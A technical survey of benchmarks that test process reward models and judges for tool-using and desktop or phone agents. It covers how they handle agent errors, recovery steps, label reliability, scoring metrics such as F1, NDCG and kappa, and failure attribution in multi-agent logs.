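Steps after the first error are hard to label, which is a reason to stop there, as ProcessBench does. For mathematical solutions, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. These rules work reasonably well for the toner order, where cancelling the order fixes the mistake and reporting success builds on it. They help less with a neutral action, such as checking the delivery date. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, does include states after a mistake. Its easier level has errors from the previous round of tool calls, and its harder level has errors that have affected several rounds.

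### Errors that the agent corrected

Li's team keeps only failed runs, so the benchmark excludes any error that the agent corrected before succeeding. Such errors may be common. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, an average of 54.9% of successful episodes across twelve benchmarks contained at least one failed action. The agents recovered from 63.7% of failed actions by the end of the episode. Robot actions can fail in ways that tool calls cannot, so the shares for tool-using agents may be quite different.

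Taking errors only from failed runs is partly defensible, because these errors are likely to be more harmful on average than errors the policy usually corrects, and a reward model that prevents them is more useful. But successful runs with a corrected error are the best source of cases about recovery. They contain both the mistake and the action that repaired it, and the final result is evidence that the repair worked. A builder who discards these runs has to use a model to predict what a good repair would have been.

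### The correction that nobody executes

The chosen action in an online case is such a guess, although it replaces the error instead of repairing it. Li and colleagues do not execute it. In the file-copying case, the cd call helps only if one directory contains both the files and backup_tests, since this version of cp needs both in the current directory. If the files are spread over several directories, the agent needs a different plan. Executing the cd call and letting the policy continue would give some evidence of whether the call helps, and the builders already had a working environment for this.

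One continuation would not be enough, because the policy may fail later for another reason. Lim and colleagues tested the effect of a single action at states just after an error. They executed the first action of either a run that went on to recover or one that did not, and then other agents took over. For errors after four or more steps, the action from the successful run raised these agents' success rate by about six to eight points. For errors after three or fewer, it made no useful difference (−1.0 points). Li's corrections replace an error rather than follow one, but there too an action that appears to lead to success may have little effect on the result.

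### Starting agents from their own errors

Two benchmarks from 2026 put agents into states that real agents reached by making mistakes, then test how they behave. Both are for agents that operate desktop computers, and neither tests reward models.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built GUI-RobustEval. A policy-induced error comes from the agent's own choice of action rather than a fault that a researcher inserts. The team collected about 1,500 failed runs by twelve agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Experts located the root-cause step of each failure and labeled it with one or more of eleven error types. They also repaired any unrelated mistakes before that step, so each history contained only the error under study.

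To run a test, the software restores a snapshot of the computer and replays the recorded actions up to d steps after the root cause, where the depth d is 0, 1, 3 or 5. A new agent receives the history and takes over without a reset. There are 1,216 such cases. Bu and colleagues measure how often the agent completes the task and how often its first thought after taking over recognises the error.

In one example, a user asks for thirty seconds of processor statistics in a file on the Desktop. The agent runs the right command from the wrong directory, so the file goes to the home folder. The file-copying case also involved a mistake about the working directory, but here the command runs without an error message. An agent that takes over a few steps later has to check where the file went.

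| Agent | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Recognises the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Every agent in the table does much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 both as taking over just after the root-cause action and as taking over after a correct history, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the error itself. But success also falls between depths 1 and 3 for all five agents, so the steps after a mistake usually lower the chance of success further.

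Some types of error are much harder to recover from than others. Agents completed 45.4% of tasks after a typing error and 43.1% after using the wrong button or menu item, but only 16.7% after misunderstanding the user's goal and 12.7% after working on the wrong file, column or slide. The last two types of error can leave the screen looking normal.

Bu's team also trained two agents on 100,000 samples each, of which 90,000 were the same. The other 10,000 showed how to respond to a mistake. The agent trained on responses to people's mistakes completed 11.5% of the tasks in GUI-RobustEval, while the one trained on responses to agents' own mistakes completed 19.5%. The experiment tested policies rather than reward models, but it suggests that the source of the errors matters as well as their number.

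Five steps may still be too few to show how long an error can stay hidden. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks that span several applications, and let agents take over up to 25 steps after the root cause. It collected 2,250 states from 619 failed runs. Errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the agent made them, and in 60% of the runs where the error became evident at all, it did so only at the last step. A reward model that checks each action against the current screen would have little chance of noticing such an error before it became evident.

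Hu's team defines a root cause as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task could still have been solved. This definition is stricter than ToolPRMBench's first error, which may be a mistake the agent soon corrects.

Six agents resumed from states in their own failed runs, without being told that anything was wrong. None recognised more than 44.0% of the errors at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in any of three attempts. Recognising the error helped surprisingly little, as runs in which the agent noticed the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Agents often identified an error but did not undo its effects.

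The success rates are low partly because every state comes from a task that the same agent had already failed. The number of states also falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, so the deeper groups contain different failures and comparisons across depths need care. Even so, recognising an error and choosing the action that repairs it are evidently separate abilities, and a test for reward models would need to cover the choice of repair.

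### Single actions at states from a rollout

Builders can create such a test by combining the two sampling methods. They let a policy run freely, stop it at any state it reaches, and sample several alternative actions there. The actions all share one history, which the policy produced and which can include its mistakes.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to train computer-using agents. It saves states from both successful and failed runs, samples new actions at each state, and has a PRM score them without executing any. The method needs no golden trajectory, so it works at states no expert would reach. But the PRM's scores are the only labels, so a benchmark for PRMs built this way would need labels from people or from what happens after the action.

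Lim and colleagues label an action by how many agents can finish the task after it. Their benchmark for reward models has 100 pairs of actions on Android devices, 72 at states just after a first error and 28 at states without one. At each state, five agents propose actions. The software executes each proposal, and a panel of twelve agents then tries to finish the task from the resulting state. Lim's team pairs the two actions with the largest difference in the number of agents that succeed, and labels the one with more successes as chosen. They drop the pair if the difference is less than two agents.

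Lim's team tested reward models trained on UI-Genie, a dataset that includes artificial errors inserted into correct runs. The best one reached 91.5% pairwise accuracy on UI-Genie but only 52% on the new benchmark. Three agents specialised in graphical interfaces scored slightly higher there, at 58% to 60%, when the team ranked the two actions in each pair by the probability the agent gave them.

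The reward model tested by Lim and colleagues scored 48.6% on the 72 pairs after an error and 60.7% on the 28 pairs without one. Its accuracy had therefore fallen by about thirty points even where there was nothing to recover from. With so few pairs, the further drop of twelve points after an error could easily be chance. These results support a broader conclusion than the one Lim and colleagues draw, which is that inserted errors do not teach a reward model about recovery.

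Some of the labels may also be wrong. If two actions were equally good and every agent on the panel had an even chance of finishing from either, then more than half the time the two counts would differ by at least two. Choosing the most different pair from several candidates makes a chance difference even more likely, although there is less noise when agents nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. A larger panel and more pairs would help with both problems, but every extra label requires complete runs on a restored device, which testing reward models on single actions was meant to avoid.

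## Human judgements of steps in recorded runs

People can also label the steps of a recorded run without comparing them to alternative actions. This doesn't require restoring a device, and the labels can cover what an agent did after its first mistake, which ToolPRMBench discards. The reward model then has to decide whether one action is good instead of picking the better of two, so its score means something different.

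### Correct, neutral and incorrect steps

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GAIA sets research questions (it has no connection with the critic by Wang's team). BFCL tests tool calls, and in τ²-Bench an agent serves customers under a company's rules. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task. The 1,000 resulting trajectories contain 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent. Experts gave each step one of three labels:

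- **Correct (+1):** the step is factually right and clearly advances the task. Finding and repairing an earlier mistake also counts.
- **Neutral (0):** the step is reasonable but achieves little, such as restating a plan or making a valid request that fails for an outside reason.
- **Incorrect (−1):** the step does harm or gets something wrong, for example by misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence or breaking a rule.

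The neutral label allows for exploration. Fan's team instructed models acting as judges to label a reasonable call that fails as neutral, but usually to label it as incorrect when the agent repeats it unchanged. The same action can therefore deserve different labels at different points in a run.

A forced choice between two actions hides the distinction between neutral and harmful actions. If a pair sets a neutral action against a correct one, a reward model passes as long as it ranks the neutral action lower, whether it scores that action as harmless or disastrous. This matters in reinforcement learning because a heavy penalty for harmless exploration can teach an agent not to look for information.

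*CUARewardBench* largely leaves out such steps. Its annotators selected 346 key actions, 182 good and 164 bad, from 272 desktop runs by seven agents on OSWorld. Some of the bad actions come from successful runs, so a judge can't succeed just by working out how the run ended. Choosing decisive actions makes the labels clearer, but most actions in a run are not decisive, and the benchmark gives little evidence of how a reward model would score those.

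The two benchmarks also treat bad luck differently. Fan and colleagues tell judges to assess a step by what the agent could know at the time. *CUARewardBench* compares the chance of success before the action with the chance afterwards, given the resulting screen. If an agent opens a settings panel in the documented way and a bug crashes the program, losing unsaved work, the step is probably neutral under Fan's instructions but bad under *CUARewardBench*'s definition, because the chance of success fell. Fan's instructions are better suited to reward models that score actions before execution, since such a model could not have predicted the crash.

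### Errors that follow from earlier ones

Once an agent has made a mistake, Fan's annotators mark every later step that depends on it as incorrect. This continues until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an independent part of the task. An invented continuation of the toner example shows the effect of this error-propagation rule:

| Step | Agent's action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the March order | Correct |
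| 2 | Opens the office directory, which is temporarily unavailable | Neutral |
| 3 | Orders two cartridges to the old address | Incorrect |
| 4 | Looks up the delivery date of that order | Incorrect, because it depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Tells the user that the cartridges will reach Leeds on Tuesday | Incorrect |
| 6 | Notices the address and cancels the order | Correct |

Step 4 is an ordinary lookup that does no further harm, and annotators without a rule might well disagree about how to label it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with step-by-step reasoning, avoids this ambiguity by recording only the position of the first error, much as ProcessBench and ToolPRMBench do. Fan's rule settles the label by convention, which lets the benchmark keep step 6, a decision about recovery.

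The share of steps labelled incorrect ranges from 32% on BFCL to 65% on HotpotQA in failed runs, and from 4% to 14% in successful runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action. But a single early mistake that the agent never corrected could produce the same figures, because under the rule, annotators would mark every step that depended on it as incorrect.

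Run length also affects comparisons between agents, so a high share of correct steps is weak evidence of a good agent. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan's team found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could add more incorrect steps. Suppose two agents each take three correct steps and make the same mistake on the fourth. If one stops there and the other takes eight more steps that are wrong because of the mistake, their shares of correct steps are 75% and 25%, although neither completed the task.

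CUAStepBench, from *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on judging agents that operate computers and phones, uses a narrower definition of error. Annotators labelled every executed step as correct or erroneous, and a step was erroneous only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result. A detour counts as correct, and so does ignoring a warning if the agent later recovers. About 10% of the steps are errors, compared with roughly a third in AgentProcessBench. The definitions explain only part of this gap, because the tasks and agents also differ.

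### Judges approve too many steps

Fan's team gave 20 language models the complete runs, asked them to label every step, and scored the labels with two measures. StepAcc is the share of steps on which the model's label matches the experts' label (it is unrelated to the step accuracy of the web benchmarks). FirstErrAcc is the share of runs in which the model and the experts mark the same step as the first incorrect one. A run also counts as a match if neither marks any step as incorrect.

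The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, with a StepAcc of 81.6% and a FirstErrAcc of 65.8%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning reached 71.0% and 57.5%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are not the limits of current judges. The gap between the two measures probably comes partly from error propagation. A judge that notices a mistake two steps late misses the first error, but can still label most of the dependent steps correctly. FirstErrAcc also fell more than StepAcc on the longest quarter of runs, by 11 to 22 points, depending on the judge, compared with 4 to 13.

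FirstErrAcc counts each run once, so a long chain of dependent errors does not dominate it. But a judge that never reports an error gets full credit on every flawless run, whereas it would score zero on ProcessBench's harmonic mean. On HotpotQA, where 161 of the 250 runs succeeded, three Llama models scored 54% to 60% on FirstErrAcc but only 35% to 46% on StepAcc. The credit for flawless runs may explain this gap. A judge that labels many correct steps neutral would show the same pattern, since neutral labels lower StepAcc but do not count as errors.

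Judges more generally made the opposite mistake of labelling too many steps correct. Fan's team found this in the confusion patterns of both the strongest closed judge and the strongest open one. The step shares and run lengths in the paper imply that a judge that labelled every step "correct" would have a StepAcc of about 63% overall and 77% on BFCL. Most of the eleven models in the paper's open-source group score below 63% overall. Only three of the 20 judges score above 77% on BFCL, one of them by about a point.

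Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise, and judges most often mistook them for correct ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores a page it has retrieved. But they instructed judges to disregard what happened later, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than poor judgement.

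The open models tested on *CUARewardBench* show the same tendency. Given the run up to the screen that followed the action, Qwen2.5-VL-72B approved 83% of the good actions but also 65% of the bad ones, and GLM-4.5V, the most accurate single model, approved 89% of the good actions and 56% of the bad ones. GLM-4.5V's overall accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 52.6% for approving every action.

Seeing the rest of the run might help a judge. With a second prompt, which showed the complete run, GLM-4.5V approved only 32% of the bad actions but also only 66% of the good ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. *CUARewardBench* attributes this stricter judgement to the later steps. But four of the six models tested with both prompts became more lenient with the complete run. The two prompts also contained different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later steps.

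Wan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, although it concerned verdicts on whole runs. They took 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to decide whether the task was complete, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge wrongly accepted more failures. Adding the same number of meaningless images did not have this effect. Showing a judge more of a run can evidently make it more lenient, even when it has the decisive screenshot.

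One partial remedy is to let judges abstain. *CUARewardBench* combined three verdicts from two models and accepted a decision only when all three agreed. By the reported rates, this method reached a decision on only about 45% of the actions, but about 83% of those decisions were right, making it much more reliable than any single model.

### When errors are rare

CUAStepBench contains 278 runs across 177 applications. About 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that calls every step correct is right 90% of the time without finding a single error. Wan's team therefore report the F1 score for error steps, which combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of flagged steps that really are errors, and recall R is the share of errors that the judge flags:

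F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. SeekJudge, the team's own system, condenses a run into a text timeline and then questions a model about individual screenshots. The table compares two versions of SeekJudge with CUAJudge, an earlier system that the team supplied with its own prompt for labelling steps. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 errors in 5,000 steps.

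| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | – | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 90.6% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% | 89.2% |
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% | 89.8% |

CUAJudge ranks first by accuracy, although it finds only one error in eight, and both versions of SeekJudge rank below a judge that flags nothing. This is because flagging steps raises accuracy only if more than half of the flags are right. Ranking by F1 is more useful here, but even the best judge in the table misses more than half of the errors, and slightly more than half of its flags are false alarms.

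A weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common errors are. SeekJudge-9B flags 33.1% of the errors and, by the same calculation, about 4.6% of the correct steps. If it kept those rates on a benchmark where half the steps were errors, its precision would rise to about 88% and its F1 to about 48%. F1 scores from CUAStepBench are therefore not comparable with those from a benchmark with a different error rate.

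The selection of runs also affects the scores. Wan's team ran SeekJudge on a pool of candidate runs, using the larger models that SeekJudge-9B learned from, and kept the runs that it could not confidently classify as successes or failures. This makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary sample of runs, on which judges would probably score higher.

It is less clear whether the selection favours SeekJudge. The filter removed runs on which SeekJudge was confident and wrong, while any confident mistakes by other judges could remain, but it also removed runs on which SeekJudge was confident and right. Wan and colleagues cite results on AgentRewardBench, whose runs they did not select. SeekJudge-9B led CUAJudge by 14.0 F1 points there and by 5.7 on CUAStepBench. This is reasonable evidence that the filter did not inflate SeekJudge's lead on verdicts about whole runs. AgentRewardBench has no step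 labels, so the comparison doesn't test whether the same is true for single steps.

### Several good actions on one page

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels the other actions an agent could have taken at a step as well as the one it took. Its benchmark, BBBench, uses 591 recorded pages from Android apps. For each page, the team collected the available buttons, links and fields, and added mistakes that a model proposed. People then sorted the resulting 18,192 candidate actions, about 31 per page, into four levels.

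In one example, the user wants to find OpenAI's YouTube channel and subscribe, and the agent has already reached the channel page:

- An **optimal** action advances the task by the most efficient route, such as pressing "Subscribe".
- A **suboptimal** action also advances the task but takes unnecessary steps, such as opening the channel's menu.
- A **semantic distractor** is related to the task but does not advance it, such as clicking the search bar again.
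- An **unrelated error** has no connection with the task, such as returning to the phone's home screen.

This page has two optimal actions, six suboptimal ones, four distractors and 24 unrelated errors. The average page in BBBench has nearly four actions that advance the task. That number somewhat overstates how many different routes there are, since the two optimal actions on this page are the "Subscribe" button and the edge of the same button. But the channel menu is a separate route, and offline sampling might label it as wrong.

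Sun's team measured how often a model ranked an action above another action from the next level down on the same page. Ties count as half a point, so guessing gives 50%. BBCritic-7B is the team's own model.

| Model | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.9% | 47.2% | 66.1% |
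| Critic by Wang's team | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |

The middle column matters most because it compares actions that advance the task with actions that do not. The 14 models in the full results scored between 40% and 62% on this comparison. They were much better at distinguishing the best route from a detour than a detour from a plausible mistake. A benchmark that only paired optimal actions with unrelated ones would not detect this weakness.

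The scoring may explain part of the weakness. General models rated each action from 0 to 10, and tied ratings pull their results towards 50%. For critics trained to answer "Correct" or "Wrong", Sun and colleagues used only the model's raw score for the word "Correct". On the YouTube page, the critic by Wang's team answered "Correct" for "Subscribe" and "Wrong" for clearing the search box, but its raw score for "Correct" was higher for clearing the search box. Ranking by that score contradicts the critic's answers, so the table may understate its ability.

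The graded labels can also be used to score the whole ranking, with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each action earns 7, 3, 1 or 0 points according to its level, divided by log₂(r + 1), where r is its position in the ranking. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. GPT-5 scored 84.5% over complete pages. NDCG gives partial credit for ranking a valid detour first, but also for ranking a mistake first. With one optimal action, one suboptimal action and one distractor, a model that puts the suboptimal action first and the optimal one second gets 84%. A model that puts the distractor first and the optimal action second gets 74%. Best-of-n search executes the top-ranked action, so it would take a useful action in the first case and a wrong one in the second, although the scores differ by only ten points.

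### Where pairs work better

Because every pair contains a good action, a reward model that rates good actions 9 and bad ones 8 would pass every pair. But its high scores for bad actions would not prompt the software to stop, ask the user or sample again when every candidate is bad. Step labels expose this problem because the model has to recognise a bad action without a better one to compare it with.

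The same leniency does no harm when the policy has proposed at least one good action, because best-of-n search uses only the order of the scores, and rating every action two points too high doesn't change that order. A pairwise test would show that a model with this bias ranks well, while a test with absolute labels would penalise it for approving bad actions. Random guessing also gets the same score on pairs however common errors are, so pairwise tests avoid the problems with accuracy and F1.

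The shared history of a pair also prevents a general impression that the agent is doing badly from favouring either action. In AgentProcessBench, such an impression can help a judge considerably. A hypothetical judge could know only whether each HotpotQA run succeeded, and label every step correct in successful runs and incorrect in failed ones. The reported shares imply that it would reach a StepAcc of about 73%, which only three of the 20 judges exceeded. Real judges must infer the outcome, but they see the complete run, including the agent's final answer.

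The most important advantage of pairs for live agents is that the judge assesses an action before anyone executes it, as with the candidates in BBBench. The judges in the other three benchmarks see what happened next. In the toner example, a confirmation that shows the old address makes the mistake at step 3 much easier to spot. A judge that marks the step as incorrect after seeing the confirmation might still have approved the order when there was time to prevent the mistake.

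## Whether the labels are right

A test case is only useful if the chosen action really is better than the rejected one. This is hard to guarantee because an action that differs from the expert's may be just as good. Kim and colleagues give an example from online shopping, where an agent searching for a camera can either type in the search box directly or click on it first. If the expert typed directly and a policy proposes clicking first, a simple comparison labels the policy's action wrong, although both lead to the same page of results. A reward model that slightly prefers the click would then fail the case without having made a mistake.

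### What a correct label requires

A correct label means that the chosen action has the higher value V, its chance of leading to eventual success. For a history h, the label is correct if

V(h, a⁺) > V(h, a⁻)

The label is wrong if the inequality is reversed, and the pair has no correct label if the two values are equal. The values in the search box example are nearly equal, because clicking first matters only if the agent has a tight step limit or might make a mistake on the extra step.

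The probability has to cover facts that the history does not reveal. In the dentist example, the user wanted the appointment moved to Friday unless Friday was taken. If Friday is free, moving the appointment without checking the calendar works as well as checking first, so a builder who looks only at the actual calendar would wrongly conclude that the pair is a tie. Checking first is more likely to succeed across all the calendars the user might have.

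The inequality also depends on which policy takes the remaining steps. A strong policy recovers from most reversible mistakes, so both probabilities may be close to 1 and differ very little. A weak policy may never finish the task after the same mistake. WebRewardBench, ToolPRMBench and AgentProcessBench use rules, models or people to judge which actions are good, rather than estimating these probabilities.

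### Rules by action type

For WebRewardBench, Kim's team first removed doubtful rejected actions with rules that depend on what the expert did:

- If the expert scrolled or went to a web address, any other type of action counts as wrong. The same goes for sending the user a message, except that GPT-4o also checks whether the answer is correct.
- If the expert dragged an item, anything other than a drag, a scroll or a hover counts as wrong.
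- If the expert clicked, an action counts as wrong if it targets a different element and does not amount to the same thing.
- A click and a fill on the same element do not count as wrong if they differ only in order.

The last rule deals with the search box, but the first is much cruder. For example, the expert might scroll down to a "Contact us" link at the bottom of the page, while a policy opens a "Help" menu at the top that contains the same link. The first rule marks the policy's action as wrong because the two actions are of different types.

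Kim and colleagues admit that the rules "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases". They used only the rules for their training data, but also filtered the benchmark's actions by hand. They give no agreement figure for this check, so readers can't tell how many valid actions remain among the rejected ones. Each step has four rejected actions, which makes it more likely that at least one is valid. If each had an independent 4% chance of being as good as the chosen action, about 15% of steps (1 − 0.96⁴) would contain at least one such action.

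The chosen action can also be wrong. A golden trajectory completes the task, but some of its actions may not have helped. When Kim's team collected human demonstrations for the training data, managers reviewed them all and discarded 15% of the material as erroneous or low-quality.

### Votes by language models

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a golden trajectory may not be the only valid one, and that the model annotating their online cases may pick the wrong step or propose a bad correction. They therefore had GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku separately judge whether the chosen action in each case was strictly better than the rejected one, which should exclude ties. They kept a case if all three answers were yes and discarded it if all three were no. People checked some of the cases with split votes. The paper doesn't report how many votes were split or clearly explain what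 happened to the split cases that nobody checked.

The models' verdicts agreed with human judgement on 96 of 100 randomly sampled results, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. If the agreement rate for the 445 test cases fell in the same range, about 9 to 45 of them would have doubtful labels.

The true number could be higher or lower, for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues drew the sample from all the results that the models had verified, which may include cases the models voted to discard. Agreement on those cases isn't evidence that the labels kept in the benchmark are right. Second, a person can make the same mistake as the models. In the file-copying case, for example, someone who knows Unix well and skims the tool description might approve the invalid cp call.

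Unanimous voting also favours easy cases. Suppose the builders' label is right, and each of the three models independently votes yes with probability 0.95 if the case is easy and 0.6 if it is subtle. All three then vote yes on 86% of the easy cases (0.95³) but only 22% of the subtle ones (0.6³), so an easy case is about four times as likely to enter the benchmark without a human check. Real models share training data and tendencies, so their votes are not independent, but the filter still favours cases on which models agree.

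The most serious loss is the cases that are removed because all three models wrongly reject the builders' correct label. A reward model built from a strong language model would mislead a search on these decisions, so they are among the most valuable cases a benchmark could have.

Voting can also favor some of the models that Li and colleagues test. GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku both voted on the labels, and Gemini-2.5-flash is an older relative of the third judge. GPT-5 agreed with the label of every case that passed unanimously, which gives it an advantage over an equally good model from outside the panel. That advantage does not guarantee a high score everywhere, since GPT-5 scores only 44.1% on the BFCL cases. Benchmark builders could avoid the problem by leaving the judges out of the evaluation, or by having people decide all the split votes and some of the unanimous ones.

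### Agreement between people

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had two experts label every trajectory independently and then settle their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, the experts gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because most steps are correct and both experts use that label often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

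κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Fan's team reports a kappa of 0.767, which implies that pₑ was about 53%. The experts therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The figures of 96% and 89.1% don't show that three models label more reliably than two experts. The models in ToolPRMBench answered a yes-or-no question, and high agreement is easy to reach if the answer is nearly always yes. If the models and the human checker each said yes to 90% of the cases, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and the 96% would correspond to a kappa of 0.78, almost the same as for the experts.

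Fan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the same steps as the experts, and each model matched the final labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. Giving every step one of three labels is harder than choosing the better of two actions, so the votes in ToolPRMBench are probably more accurate than these models' labels.

The experts could see the three models' labels and the tasks' official solutions while they worked. Fan's team had instructed them to verify every step themselves, but the models' labels may still have influenced them. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 89.1% and conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias.

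The 89.1% is agreement between two individuals, while the 84.06% is agreement with labels that two people had already discussed, which should be easier to match. The models' labels therefore probably had a little more influence than the five-point gap suggests. Some of that influence may have been good, since a model's label can help a tired annotator notice a real mistake.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

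The online cases in ToolPRMBench depend on a language model's ability to find the first error in a failed run. Research on automatic failure attribution tests a similar ability, mostly in systems where several agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 such systems. A label in each log marks the step with the decisive error.

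To define this error, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Under this definition, the earliest decisive error is just the first error if correcting it makes every later action correct as well. That correction would rescue any run that could still have succeeded at that point. But Zhang's team describes the annotators' job as picking out the most severe mistakes, which may come later. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labeling, or nearly half an hour per log, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

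The task was hard for models too. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o: showing it the whole log, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. Showing it one step at a time worked best, but GPT-4o still identified the labelled step in only 14.2% of cases on average.

Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Who&When. The table shows the share of logs in which each model named the labelled step.

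| Logs in Who&When | Random guess | GPT-4o, best result | Five models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 10 steps) | 19.1% | 25.5% | 43–52% |
| Longer (5 to 130 steps) | 4.2% | 8.8% | 25–39% |

The two studies used different prompts, and the 2026 percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 longer ones. The best score on the longer logs would then be 11 out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%. The scores show a clear improvement over GPT-4o but don't establish how the five new models rank.

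Zheng's team also found that small open models contain more information about the error than their answers show. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B identified the labelled step in 14.3% of the short logs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations identified it in 47.6%. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place errors. It could still be a cheap way to label more logs for a builder who already has some labelled failures.

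Incomplete logs cause some of the remaining errors. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from its logs, because the logs record each agent's output but not its input. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search these records found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs. When the team withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the share fell to 17%.

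Even with complete records, people disagree about which step to blame. In their first round, TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) TraceElephant also defines that step differently from ToolPRMBench, as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, TraceElephant treats the mistake as recoverable until that agent misses it.

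In the toner example, suppose one agent invents an item number at step 2 and a second agent, which checks orders, approves it at step 4. ToolPRMBench would mark step 2 as the error, but TraceElephant would mark step 4. A model that names step 2 would then be scored as wrong on TraceElephant, so a low score in failure attribution partly reflects disagreement about which step counts as the error.

The annotator in ToolPRMBench probably makes fewer mistakes than these results suggest, because it can compare the run with a golden trajectory or a list of milestones, while the models in the attribution studies had at most the correct final answer. A test case can be valid even when the annotator names the wrong step. If it misses the first error but finds a later one and corrects it well, the chosen action is still better than the rejected one, although the history contains an unmarked mistake.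 The label is wrong only if the rejected action was at least as good as the proposed correction, and the three voting models have to detect such cases.

### Running both actions to the end

Builders can also estimate the two values in the inequality directly by running a policy to the end of the task n times after each action, much as Lim and colleagues did with their panel of agents.

The cost depends on how far apart the two actions are. If the true chances of success are p₊ and p₋, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

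√( p₊(1 − p₊)/n + p₋(1 − p₋)/n )

If the chances are 60% and 40%, n must be 48 for the difference of 20 points to equal two standard errors. That means 96 runs for one test case and 42,720 for the 445 test cases in ToolPRMBench. If the chances are 55% and 45%, n rises to 198. Subtle mistakes most need checking, but each takes hundreds of runs to confirm, while a fatal mistake takes only a few.

Benchmark builders cannot check labels by trying out purchases and other irreversible actions on live websites. To check the labels in WebRewardBench this way, they would first need a working copy of each website.

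Even where runs are possible, they can give the wrong answer. A check of the final state may miss harm along the way, such as an email sent to the wrong person before the agent completes the task. In the dentist example, every run would start from the same calendar, so if Friday was free, the runs would show no benefit from checking the calendar. The builder would have to vary the calendar across runs to detect that benefit.

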